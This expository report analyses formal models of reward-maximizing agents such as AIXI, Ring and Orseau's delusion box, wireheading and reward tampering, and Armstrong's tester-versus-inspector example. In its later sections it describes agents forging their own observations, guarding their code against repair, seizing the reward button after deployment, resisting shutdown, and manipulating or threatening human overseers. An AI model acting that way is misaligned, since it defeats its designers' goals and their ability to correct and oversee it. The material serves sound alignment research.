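# Designer-relative and agent-relative reward in formal models of reward-maximizing agents

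## Reward, objective and purpose in formal models of agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. The people who build an agent use reward to steer it toward a task, for example by giving it a point for winning a game or a penalty for a collision. Theorists also study idealized agents with unlimited computing power, the best known of which is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. In these models, if an agent can get control of the channel through which its reward arrives, the best possible behaviour may be to set the reward to its maximum and keep it there, even though the task stays undone. Calling this a failure requires a standard other than the reward the agent received.

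### The interaction loop and AIXI's rule

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent produces an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with an observation $o_k$, which might be a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a real number. Cycle $k+1$ then begins. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards up to some point, and it is the only information the agent has. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines (the standard mathematical idealization of a computer) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Reward in this model is a symbol that the environment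 writes and the agent reads, and the definition does not require anything more, such as that the agent deserve it.

The whole of AIXI fits on one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is over programs $q$, each of which is one hypothesis about how the environment works. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which runs $q$ on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The condition under the sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the history. Each remaining program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. This weighting is AIXI's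 prior, its starting distribution of belief, and it favors simple explanations. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that the history contradicts.

The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, $m$. The sums over $o$ and $r$ average that total over everything the environment might send back, and each max picks the action with the highest average. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will choose its later actions after it has seen the earlier observations. The agent maximizes the total rather than the next reward alone. In Hutter's 2003 example, an agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward only at the end of each win. If it maximized just the next reward, it would play very bad chess. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, and AIXI serves as a theoretical limit on what an agent could achieve.

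### From summed reward to a utility function

Nothing in this machinery forces the quantity in the bracket to be reward. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a more general agent with a utility function $u(h)$, a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history $h$. The value of a history is then

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

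Here $\rho$ is the agent's belief about what it will observe next, $|h|$ is the length of the history, and $w$ is a horizon function that sets how much each future step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value. The definition is recursive, so it adds up $u$ at every step along each possible future.

A reinforcement learner is the special case $u(h)=r_{|h|}$, where the reward is one component of the observation and utility equals the latest reward, regardless of the rest of the history. If the horizon function gives equal weight to every step inside a fixed window, the recursion adds up successive rewards as Hutter's bracket does. If $\rho$ is also AIXI's prior, the agent is AIXI. Other choices of $u$ give agents with other aims. For instance, an agent's utility can be 1 at the moment its observations show that a goal has been reached and 0 at all other times.

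AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, covers only agents that maximize an external reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. They do this partly for safety. They write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so it makes sense to look for agents whose final goals a user can specify. They also quote Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as the maximization of a summed reward signal. If the hypothesis is right, utility functions add no new goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the signal will keep representing the goal once the agent can interfere with it.

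A utility function over histories does not by itself remove that worry either. A history records what reached the agent, and Ring and Orseau found that agents with aims other than reward will also falsify their own observations when they can.

### Signal, agent's objective, designer's objective

Some formal definitions of reward, like everyday talk of it, blur several distinctions. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, a 2018 paper on approximations to AIXI, introduces reward as information that "reflects how well the agent has been behaving" and, in the same sentence, gives the agent's purpose as maximizing the expected sum of it. This combines a signal, an appraisal of conduct and a purpose, but only the signal and the purpose appear in the mathematics. The appraisal is an assumption about whoever or whatever sends the signal.

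Hutter's 2003 account is more careful, though it still keeps the formal stipulation close to its human interpretation. He stipulates that the agent's goal should be to maximize the rewards it receives, because people will be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". When reward has only two values, he reads 1 as "good" or "correct" and 0 as "bad" or "error". The stipulation is part of the model, but this reading depends on people assigning the ones and zeros as they intend, which the equations don't guarantee.

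Observed reward is the signal the agent receives, including any changes made to it along the way. The agent's objective is the quantity its decision rule maximizes, which for AIXI is the expected sum of observed reward. The designer's objective is what the people who built the agent wanted it to achieve. Hutter gives his at the start of the same paper, where he writes that AI systems should be useful to humans, but the formula has no term for usefulness to humans.

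Some later notation represents what the designer wanted. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, writes reward as $R(S_t;\Theta^R)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and the parameter $\Theta^R$ determines what the function rewards. The value $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the reward function implemented at time $t$, and $\Theta^R_*$ stands for the one the designer intended. Only the implemented parameter has a time index, because it can change while the intention stays fixed. Work that searches for good reward functions also separates the designer's objective from the agent's reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes earlier research in which an evolutionary search selects the agent's reward function, with the designer's fitness as the criterion, and the agent maximizes the result. A few models go further and, unlike AIXI, stipulate a true reward for each situation, which the agent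 may never see.

### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Observed reward can diverge from the designer's objective even when the process that produces the reward is intact. In reward gaming, an agent raises observed reward by exploiting a flaw in that process without changing it. Ring and Orseau mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore; it soon learns that driving in circles is optimal. Cases like this are common enough that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers expect any reward function to have loopholes.

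Reward tampering means raising observed reward by changing the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the function's input. The distinction between gaming and tampering matters in practice because a better reward function can in principle fix gaming, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward function, however good it was.

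Wireheading is the older and looser term for an agent stimulating its own reward channel instead of doing its task. Authors disagree on what it covers. *Causal Machine Learning* limits it to rewriting the reward function's code. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) includes any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, and counts wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats wireheading and tampering as names for the same research topic and reserves "reward hacking" for agents that exploit a badly specified objective.

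### Two measures of falling short

With the objectives separated, "falling short" needs two definitions. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule that maps histories to actions, and let $\mu$ be the environment the agent is really in. Write $V_\mu(\pi)$ for the total observed reward that the policy can expect there, and $D_\mu(\pi)$ for the expected value, by the designer's objective, of what the policy brings about. Then

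$$\Delta_{\text{agent}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\mu(\pi')-V_\mu(\pi)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{designer}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}D_\mu(\pi')-D_\mu(\pi)$$

These are the agent-relative and designer-relative shortfalls. Neither can be negative, and each is zero exactly when no available policy does better on the corresponding objective. Both lines use the same policy and environment, so any difference between the shortfalls comes from the choice of objective.

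In a simple example, an agent chooses once between working and tampering with its reward signal. If it works, it observes a reward of 0.6, and the outcome is worth 0.6 to the designer. If it tampers, for example by pulling a lever that fixes the signal at 1, the work goes undone and the outcome is worth nothing to the designer.

| Action | Observed reward | Value to designer | Agent-relative shortfall | Designer-relative shortfall |
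|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tamper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The highest observed reward available is 1. Tampering achieves it, while working falls 0.4 short. The highest value available to the designer is 0.6, and tampering loses all of it. An agent that tampers has therefore followed its decision rule perfectly. Ring and Orseau write of an agent that takes such a shortcut that "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job", and add that it probably fails at the task its designers wanted done. The first claim is true when measured by observed reward, and the second when measured by value to the designer. The shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.6 do not show that tampering does more harm than working forgoes, since the designer could have scored the same outcomes from 0 to 100. Such rescaling would not change which shortfalls are zero. The shortfalls also do not determine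 who is to blame.

Tampering is optimal in this example because it does not reduce later reward, but over many cycles it might. Hutter asked in 2012 whether a robot with an AIXI brain would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small. Wyeth and Hutter work through a toy environment with the same structure, though they built it for another purpose. In each cycle the agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 carries an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total, and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. Always taking action 2 therefore has an agent-relative shortfall of 1/3, which is calculated without reference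 to any designer's wishes. Seizing the reward channel is thus optimal only where the agent can expect to keep it. Hutter's list of open questions about the robot also includes whether it would manipulate or threaten the teacher who gives the rewards. The model provides no comparable reason for restraint in that case unless the teacher can retaliate.

### Errors the agent can still make

A reward maximizer can make mistakes by its own measure. AIXI chooses the best action given its beliefs, but those beliefs can be false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by AIXI's prior. In any particular environment, another agent may do better. The definitions above capture this shortfall because they use the real environment $\mu$. If they used the agent's own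 mixture of hypotheses, AIXI's shortfall would be zero by construction, and the measure could not detect its mistakes.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example believes the lever works with probability $p$, and expects a reward of 0 if it does not. Pulling the lever then has an expected reward of $p$, while doing the job gives a certain 0.6, so the agent tampers only if $p$ exceeds 0.6. If $p=0.5$ and the lever does work, the agent does its job. It has reasoned correctly from its beliefs but receives 0.4 less reward than it could have, while the designer loses nothing. Overlooking a chance to tamper is an error for this agent in the same sense as overlooking a winning move in chess. If $p=0.9$ and the lever does not work, the agent pulls it and receives nothing. Doing the job would have been best by both objectives, and the agent falls short by 0.6 on each.

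More experience does not always correct such beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic theorem that an agent's predictions almost surely converge to the truth if the true environment is among its hypotheses. But the theorem covers only predictions along the path the agent's own policy takes, so an agent that never touches the lever can remain wrong about it indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI explores only as long as it expects exploration to increase its reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain. The true environment may also not be among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence in such a world.

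## The delusion box and the four agents offered it

The lever in the two-action example only fixed the reward at 1. In 2011 Ring and Orseau considered a more flexible device, the delusion box, which runs any program the agent writes for it and passes the output to the agent as if it came from the world. They asked which kinds of agent would use it to falsify their own observations.

### How the box works

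Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense, where the agent has a task to do. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t),\qquad a_t=\langle d_t,\,a^e_t\rangle$$

In the second equation, the agent's action has two parts. The part $a^e_t$ acts on the inner environment as any action would, and $d_t$ is the program that the box runs at that step. The inner environment has no access to this program, so it cannot penalize the agent for choosing a particular one. The box initially runs the identity function, so the agent sees exactly what the inner environment sends.

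The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts or that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored, and that the probability it gives to the box's existence, $P(DB)$, is as high as their arguments need. They intend the box to represent any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Later models reuse the idea. For example, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes its "self-delusion function" from their paper.

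All four agents choose actions using the recursive value formula given earlier. They differ only in the utility function $u$ and the horizon function $w$.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Those up to $m$ steps ahead, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
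| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | Those up to $m$ steps ahead, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the prior probability of the history | Only the step exactly $m$ ahead | Not consistently |

### The reward-seeker's threshold

Reward is part of the observation, so the box can overwrite it, and the obvious program is one that always outputs a reward of 1. A reward-maximizing agent that was certain of the box would use this program. Ring and Orseau's argument for their first statement covers an agent that is unsure about the box.

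Here $P$ stands for $P(DB)$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. The values below are per-step averages; multiplying them by the horizon length would not affect the comparison.

Suppose the agent sends the program. With probability $P$ the box exists and the reward is 1. With probability $1-P$ there is no box, and the reward could be anything, but it cannot fall below 0. So

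$$v_{\text{yes}}\;\ge\;P\cdot 1+(1-P)\cdot 0\;=\;P$$

Now suppose it doesn't. With probability $P$ the box exists unused and the agent earns $\bar r$. With probability $1-P$ there is no box, and the reward cannot exceed 1:

$$v_{\text{no}}\;\le\;P\,\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1\;=\;1-P(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is sure to use the box once the lowest possible value of using it is greater than the highest possible value of leaving it alone:

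$$P>1-P(1-\bar r)$$

$$P+P(1-\bar r)>1$$

$$P(2-\bar r)>1$$

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that earns nothing without the box ($\bar r=0$), about 0.67 for $\bar r=0.5$, and about 0.91 for $\bar r=0.9$. An agent that already does better has less to gain, so it has to be surer. At $\bar r=1$ the threshold is 1, which no probability exceeds.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because each bound assumes the case least favorable to the box. In the lever example, the agent tampered as soon as its probability passed 0.6, whereas the formula with $\bar r=0.6$ gives 0.71. The true threshold can be lower still. If a program sent to a nonexistent box does no harm, and the agent earns $\bar r$ in a world without a box, then using the box is worth $P+(1-P)\bar r$ and not using it is worth $\bar r$, so any probability above zero is enough if $\bar r$ is below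 1. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" the point where the inequality holds.

This derivation uses only observed reward and the agent's beliefs about it. Each line can be checked without knowing what the agent was built for, so the result concerns only the agent's objective. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either. A Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. Its failure to avoid the box is unsurprising, since a proof that the box increases observed reward would be correct.

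The argument is weakest in explaining how $P$ gets high enough. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard restates the argument and says that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. But AIXI explores only while it expects exploration to increase its reward, so a similar agent that already receives a reward of 0.9 may never collect the evidence that would justify using the box.

### A goal defined on observations

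A goal-seeker can use the delusion box to fake reaching its goal, just as the reward-seeker uses it to forge a reward. In Ring and Orseau's definition, the goal-seeker's utility has the form $g(o_1,\dots,o_{|h|})$, a function of the observations the agent has received. Suppose the designers want a robot to bring a cup to a desk, and count the goal as reached when the camera shows the cup there. An image of the cup from the desk and an identical image from the box produce the same utility, because $g$ depends only on the observations and not on where the cup actually is.

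The agent's preference for reaching its goal early then counts in favor of forgery. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of steps that reaching it in the inner environment takes. A goal reached $k$ steps ahead is worth $2^{-k}$. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P\cdot2^{-n}$, and doing without it at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box no later than when

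$$P>2^{\,n-l}$$

If fetching the cup takes five steps and forging the picture takes one, the goal-seeker's bound is $2^{-4}$, or about 0.06. It rises to 1 only if the real route is as short as the forged one. The reward-seeker's bound never falls below 0.5.

An agent that pursues a goal instead of reward must forge observations that the goal has been met rather than a reward signal, but both inputs pass through the delusion box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that these results concern agents whose utility depends only on observations, and he proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

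### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeker scores a point whenever its prediction matches its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue that it will learn about the box first, even if its designer hoped it would learn how the world works. Such a predictor makes roughly $-\log\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned environment $q$, because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses' total weight. If the true environment started with a weight of one in a billion, that comes to about 30 errors. The true environment is only one of those that contain a box, so together they must weigh more than it does. If their combined weight were one in a thousand, about 10 errors would be enough to convince the agent that some box exists. It can then program the box to output an endless row of zeros, for example, and predict them perfectly. It no longer observes the rest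 of the world, which would have taken about 20 more errors to learn.

For the knowledge-seeker, $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the hypotheses consistent with the history so far, so the utility $-\rho(h)$ rises as hypotheses are ruled out. This utility lies between $-1$ and 0, outside the range the paper gives for utilities, but adding 1 would fix that without changing any choice. The box is of little use to this agent. Its outputs can show that a box exists, but otherwise they only repeat what the agent's own program specifies. They cannot bring $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all environments with a box, whereas observations of the inner environment can keep reducing it toward the weight of the true environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box".

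*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the argument works if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with access to real randomness could show the agent static that the agent could never predict.

Research on similar agents suggests that static would attract the knowledge-seeking agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes an agent whose utility has the same form and explains that it seeks knowledge only in deterministic environments. In other environments, an observation can be improbable because the agent is ignorant or because the world is noisy, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise reports that agents seeking entropy, a measure of unpredictability, get distracted by noise.

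Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested this on simulated agents in small mazes. The entropy-seekers stayed near a source of noise and stopped exploring. In a separate experiment on a ten-by-ten maze, averaged over 50 runs, the entropy-seeker had explored about 87 percent of the maze after 200 steps. An agent whose utility was the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true had explored almost 99 percent. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had proposed this second utility and shown that it does not count noise as information.

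An agent that watches static forever may have no agent-relative shortfall, since $-\rho(h)$ keeps rising. "Knowledge" is the designers' name for what they hoped the formula would measure. The knowledge-seeker does resist the box, but its objective can still diverge from the designers' objective when it observes noise.

Few designers want only knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents it as an advantage that a knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher to set it tasks through rewards, but this is a drawback for someone who has a task for the agent. Hibbard similarly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialized to be a general remedy for self-delusion.

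### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, the agents lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can overwrite it. At each step, an external computer runs whatever code is there. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent if two conditions hold. First, the agent's code can take only two forms: the original, or a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. Second, the agent can still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the original reward, in a part of the observation that the box does not change. With its original code, the optimal agent sets the box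 to output 1 and receives a reward of 1 at every step. As the simpleton, it receives 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Since the two agents also have the same horizon function, the same actions are best for both.

Under the second condition, the reward-seeker can use the box to change only its reward and keep watching the world for threats. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers must replace their observations, so they can't see the world while using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. It might also pursue its goal in the world instead. The knowledge-seeker has to survive in order to learn, but it does not reduce to a survival agent, because it learns nothing from survival alone.

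The prospect of death restrained Hutter's robot from hacking its reward system. The delusion box does not harm its user, so a mortal agent has good reason to use it and then to protect the code that keeps it running. The agent would treat an engineer who came to repair it as a danger. The designers could be worse off with this agent than with one that used the box and sat idle.

The paper calls the reward sent by the inner environment the "true reward". This report uses the term differently, for a reward that depends on what the designers intended. The robot that learns to drive in circles earns the inner environment's full reward without a delusion box, even though its designers intended something else.

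### What the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they say they give proofs where possible. Hibbard comments that the arguments about the first three agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally".

The algebra behind the reward-seeker's threshold is sound if its bounds are granted, but the step from optimal agents to learning ones is more questionable. The statements about the knowledge-seeker and the mortal reward-seeker concern optimal agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behavior in the long run, "as for AIXI". However, Aslanides and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Orseau that AIXI does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, so its performance may not approach the best possible even after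 unlimited experience. The extension to learning agents is therefore a conjecture. The wider claim about survival is also a conjecture, which the paper generalizes from its special case and says holds "under reasonable circumstances".

How the agent forms its beliefs matters less to these arguments. Hibbard observes that they are not specific to AIXI's prior and still apply if the single most probable program replaces the mixture of hypotheses.

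### Whose standard the wording assumes

The mathematics uses only the agent's utility function, but the surrounding prose switches between two standards. In their introduction, Ring and Orseau write that the box "undermines the utility function of three of these agents". Later they write that the same agents use it to "(trivially) maximize their utility functions". Both statements can be true only if they use different standards. By the agent's objective, the function is intact and at its maximum. The first statement is designer-relative, because the box undermines the function's usefulness to its designers for getting work done.

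The same goes for "cheat", which they put in quotation marks when they say that the knowledge-seeker does not use the box for this purpose. Cheating means breaking a rule, and none of the agents has a rule against the box. The quotation marks suggest that the word wasn't meant as a real accusation. By contrast, their remark that the agent "is just doing its job" is the agent-relative claim already discussed.

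The conclusion calls the agents' behavior undesirable because they "no longer maximize their utility with respect to the true (inner) environment". This complaint is designer-relative, although the words "their utility" make it sound like a failure by the agents' own measure. The agents' utility functions take $o_t$, the observation that leaves the box. Measuring utility with respect to the inner environment would require applying the function to $o^e_t$, the observation that enters the box, and none of the four agents maximizes that quantity. The phrase "no longer" is also misleading, because the two quantities were equal while the box ran the identity function, and nobody could have told from the agents' behavior which one they were maximizing. Even utility computed from $o^e_t$ may be a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

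"Delusion" has a similar problem. The word ordinarily implies a false belief, which would be an error by anyone's standard, but the reward-seeker has no false belief. It uses the box because it believes, correctly, that the box exists, and it correctly predicts a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau observe that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its ability to reason and receive information from the world. The signal would delude only someone who took it as a measure of how well the task was going.

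The term "wireheading" fits better, at least for the reward-seeking agent. It comes from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current through a wire into their brains' reward centers. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box a precise analogy to those experiments for reward-seekers. The other three agents have no reward signal to stimulate, and for them he calls it a natural extrapolation.

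### A tile that sets the reward

Aslanides implemented the reward-seeker's choice in AIXIjs, a collection of AIXI-style agents that run in a web browser. The agent moves around a grid, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its own sensors, after which every observation comes with the largest reward the software can safely represent, about $10^{16}$. This agent is much weaker than AIXI because it weighs a limited set of hypotheses about the grid and estimates the value of its plans by sampling possible futures up to six steps ahead.

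At first the agent searches for the dispenser, as its designer would wish. Once the self-modification tile comes within six steps, it heads straight there. It had kept searching until then only because it could not plan far enough ahead to reach the tile. After the change, every action brings the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer useful ones. Aslanides writes in designer-relative terms that the agent subverts its designer's intentions, and in agent-relative terms that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational course for anyone who wishes to maximize rewards.

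The demonstration shows that an agent with limited foresight and an approximate planner will take the shortcut if its model includes it. It doesn't test whether an agent would discover the shortcut on its own. The agent would head for the tile from six steps away only if its model already predicted what the tile would do, which amounts to starting with a high $P(DB)$.

The tile's reward is also so large that the agent doesn't need to weigh the odds carefully. In the gridworlds that Aslanides and colleagues describe, a dispenser gives 100 at a time, so the agent could collect at most 600 in six steps. Even a one in ten trillion chance of a reward of $10^{16}$ would justify the trip. Ring and Orseau cap reward at 1, which is why the agent's confidence in the box matters in their derivation. The tile also has no counterpart to their mortal agent, because nothing in the gridworld threatens to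 undo the change. The agent therefore has nothing to protect and no reason to prefer one action to another.

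## The same button-pressing agent judged by two designers

The agent in Aslanides's gridworld raised its reward by stepping on a tile. When a person supplies the reward, an agent can also raise it by influencing that person. Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the designers chose to have a person supply the reward.

### A person at the button

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine that AIXI's programmers have a button, which they press whenever AIXI does something they like. The programmers hope that AIXI will work out what they like, so that they don't have to specify it. But AIXI would get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers. It might behave well during training and take over the button only after deployment.

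Demski and Garrabrant also consider building the button into the agent, as a box that issues rewards. The box could be intelligent enough to figure out what rewards people would want to give, and it could punish any attempt to modify it. They conclude that an agent that understands the situation will still have a motive to take control, because its objective is to get a high output from the box.

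In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter discussed manipulating people separately from hacking the reward channel. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, for instance because the reward serves a survival function, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly. Hutter thought it would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival.

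But AIXI maximizes reward, and survival matters to it only as a means of collecting more. In 2012 Hutter based his answer about drugs on long-term reward instead, and he referred readers to Ring and Orseau, whose mortal agent uses the delusion box and then guards its own code. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, describes AIXI as an agent that nobody can make solve arbitrary tasks, because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". AIXI's formula had not changed since 2005, but the forecast of what maximizing reward would lead it to do had become more pessimistic. "Degeneration" is a designer-relative word, since the agent's observed reward goes up when it hijacks the signal.

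*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as a "uniquely rational solution" by the standard of an agent that takes reward maximization seriously, and the resulting misalignment as "maximal and catastrophic" by the human standard. To keep receiving reward, the agent also has reason to prevent people from turning it off and to secure electricity and spare parts, which could mean controlling much of the economy.

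Threatening the teacher, which Hutter left as an open question, may be easier to prevent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agent called BoMAI, which interacts with a human operator in a closed room and can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, so the agent could hardly make it credible. This argument is informal and covers only threats that the operator recognizes, but the operator might also act for the agent without knowing it.

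The person's body can also be part of the reward channel. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and use that happiness to reinforce their own behavior. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he concedes that such systems might alter people so that they express more happiness. He illustrates the problem with an agent that earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward comes whether or not the agent helps.

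### The tester and the inspector

In all these cases, the designers want the person's approval to reflect how well the agent is doing. Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) describes a case in which they don't.

Some designers have built an AI and invited a person, H, to help test it. H has a button, B, to press when satisfied with the AI's conduct, and the AI's reward depends only on B. The AI manipulates or tricks H into pressing B, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

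Armstrong then supposes that H is a meddlesome government inspector whom the designers want to keep away from their research. They want H to press B, because then H will leave. The AI tricks H as before, but now this is what its designers want. The software and the behavior are the same in both cases, but Armstrong counts only the trick on the tester as wireheading.

He attributes the difference to the purpose of the button press. With a tester, the press is a proxy for the good behavior the designers want, whereas with the inspector it is the goal itself, so getting it by the surest route is efficient. He concludes that "there is no natural category called 'wireheading'", only wireheading relative to some desired goal.

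The two shortfalls defined earlier allow an exact comparison. Suppose honest work gets the button pressed 70 percent of the time and the trick gets it pressed every time. Designers who rely on a tester value honest work at 1 and the trick at 0. Designers who want to get rid of an inspector care only about whether the button is pressed, so they value honest work at 0.7 and the trick at 1.

| Action | Observed reward | Value to designers with a tester | Value to designers with an inspector |
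|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Trick | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent-relative shortfall is 0.3 for honest work and 0 for the trick, whoever H is. For the designers with a tester, the designer-relative shortfall is 0 for honest work and 1 for the trick. For the designers with an inspector, it is 0.3 for honest work and 0 for the trick. Their value column matches the reward column, so their designer-relative shortfall equals the agent-relative one whatever the agent does.

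Once someone has chosen a goal as the standard, whether the trick served that goal is a question of fact, although "the eye of the beholder" may suggest it is a matter of taste. An onlooker who is wrong about what the designers want will also be wrong about whether the agent failed them. The standard can also be someone else's goal. A government that sent the inspector to learn how the AI behaves has received a false report, even if the designers are pleased. Later experiments on language models vary what researchers tell a model about its designers' wishes.

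### Seizing the measuring system

Armstrong tried to define the term more precisely in a later post, *Defining AI wireheading*. His main example is an AI that controls the weather and receives a reward for increasing air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, modify the wire leading into the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire. It might take control of the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in extra air. Armstrong calls all of these clear cases of wireheading. The AI could also raise the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be a failure of alignment, because the AI would not be doing what people want, but Armstrong does not consider it a central example of wireheading.

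By his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving toward some goal. People must have intended the channel to measure the goal, and the manipulation must stop it from doing so. "Narrow" means the channel is much smaller than what it measures. A barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas pumping out carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere itself.

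The definition gives the same verdicts as before on the tester and the inspector. The tester's judgment is a narrow channel for measuring good behavior, and the trick breaks it. The designers never intended the inspector's press to measure anything they cared about. Armstrong makes the same point with an AI that competes against another for a high score in a game, and the people involved don't care how it gets the points. The measuring system is the true goal, so no wireheading can occur.

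Requiring the channel to be narrow separates wireheading from other alignment failures, but it leaves some cases unclear. Armstrong imagines the domes around the barometers growing and merging until one dome covers the planet. The AI has then raised the pressure everywhere, and he would no longer call it wireheading. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, so an optimal agent would jump from small domes to a single large one. That may be right about optimal agents, but Armstrong's point is about what counts as wireheading, and a medium-sized dome would be hard to classify even if no optimal agent would build it.

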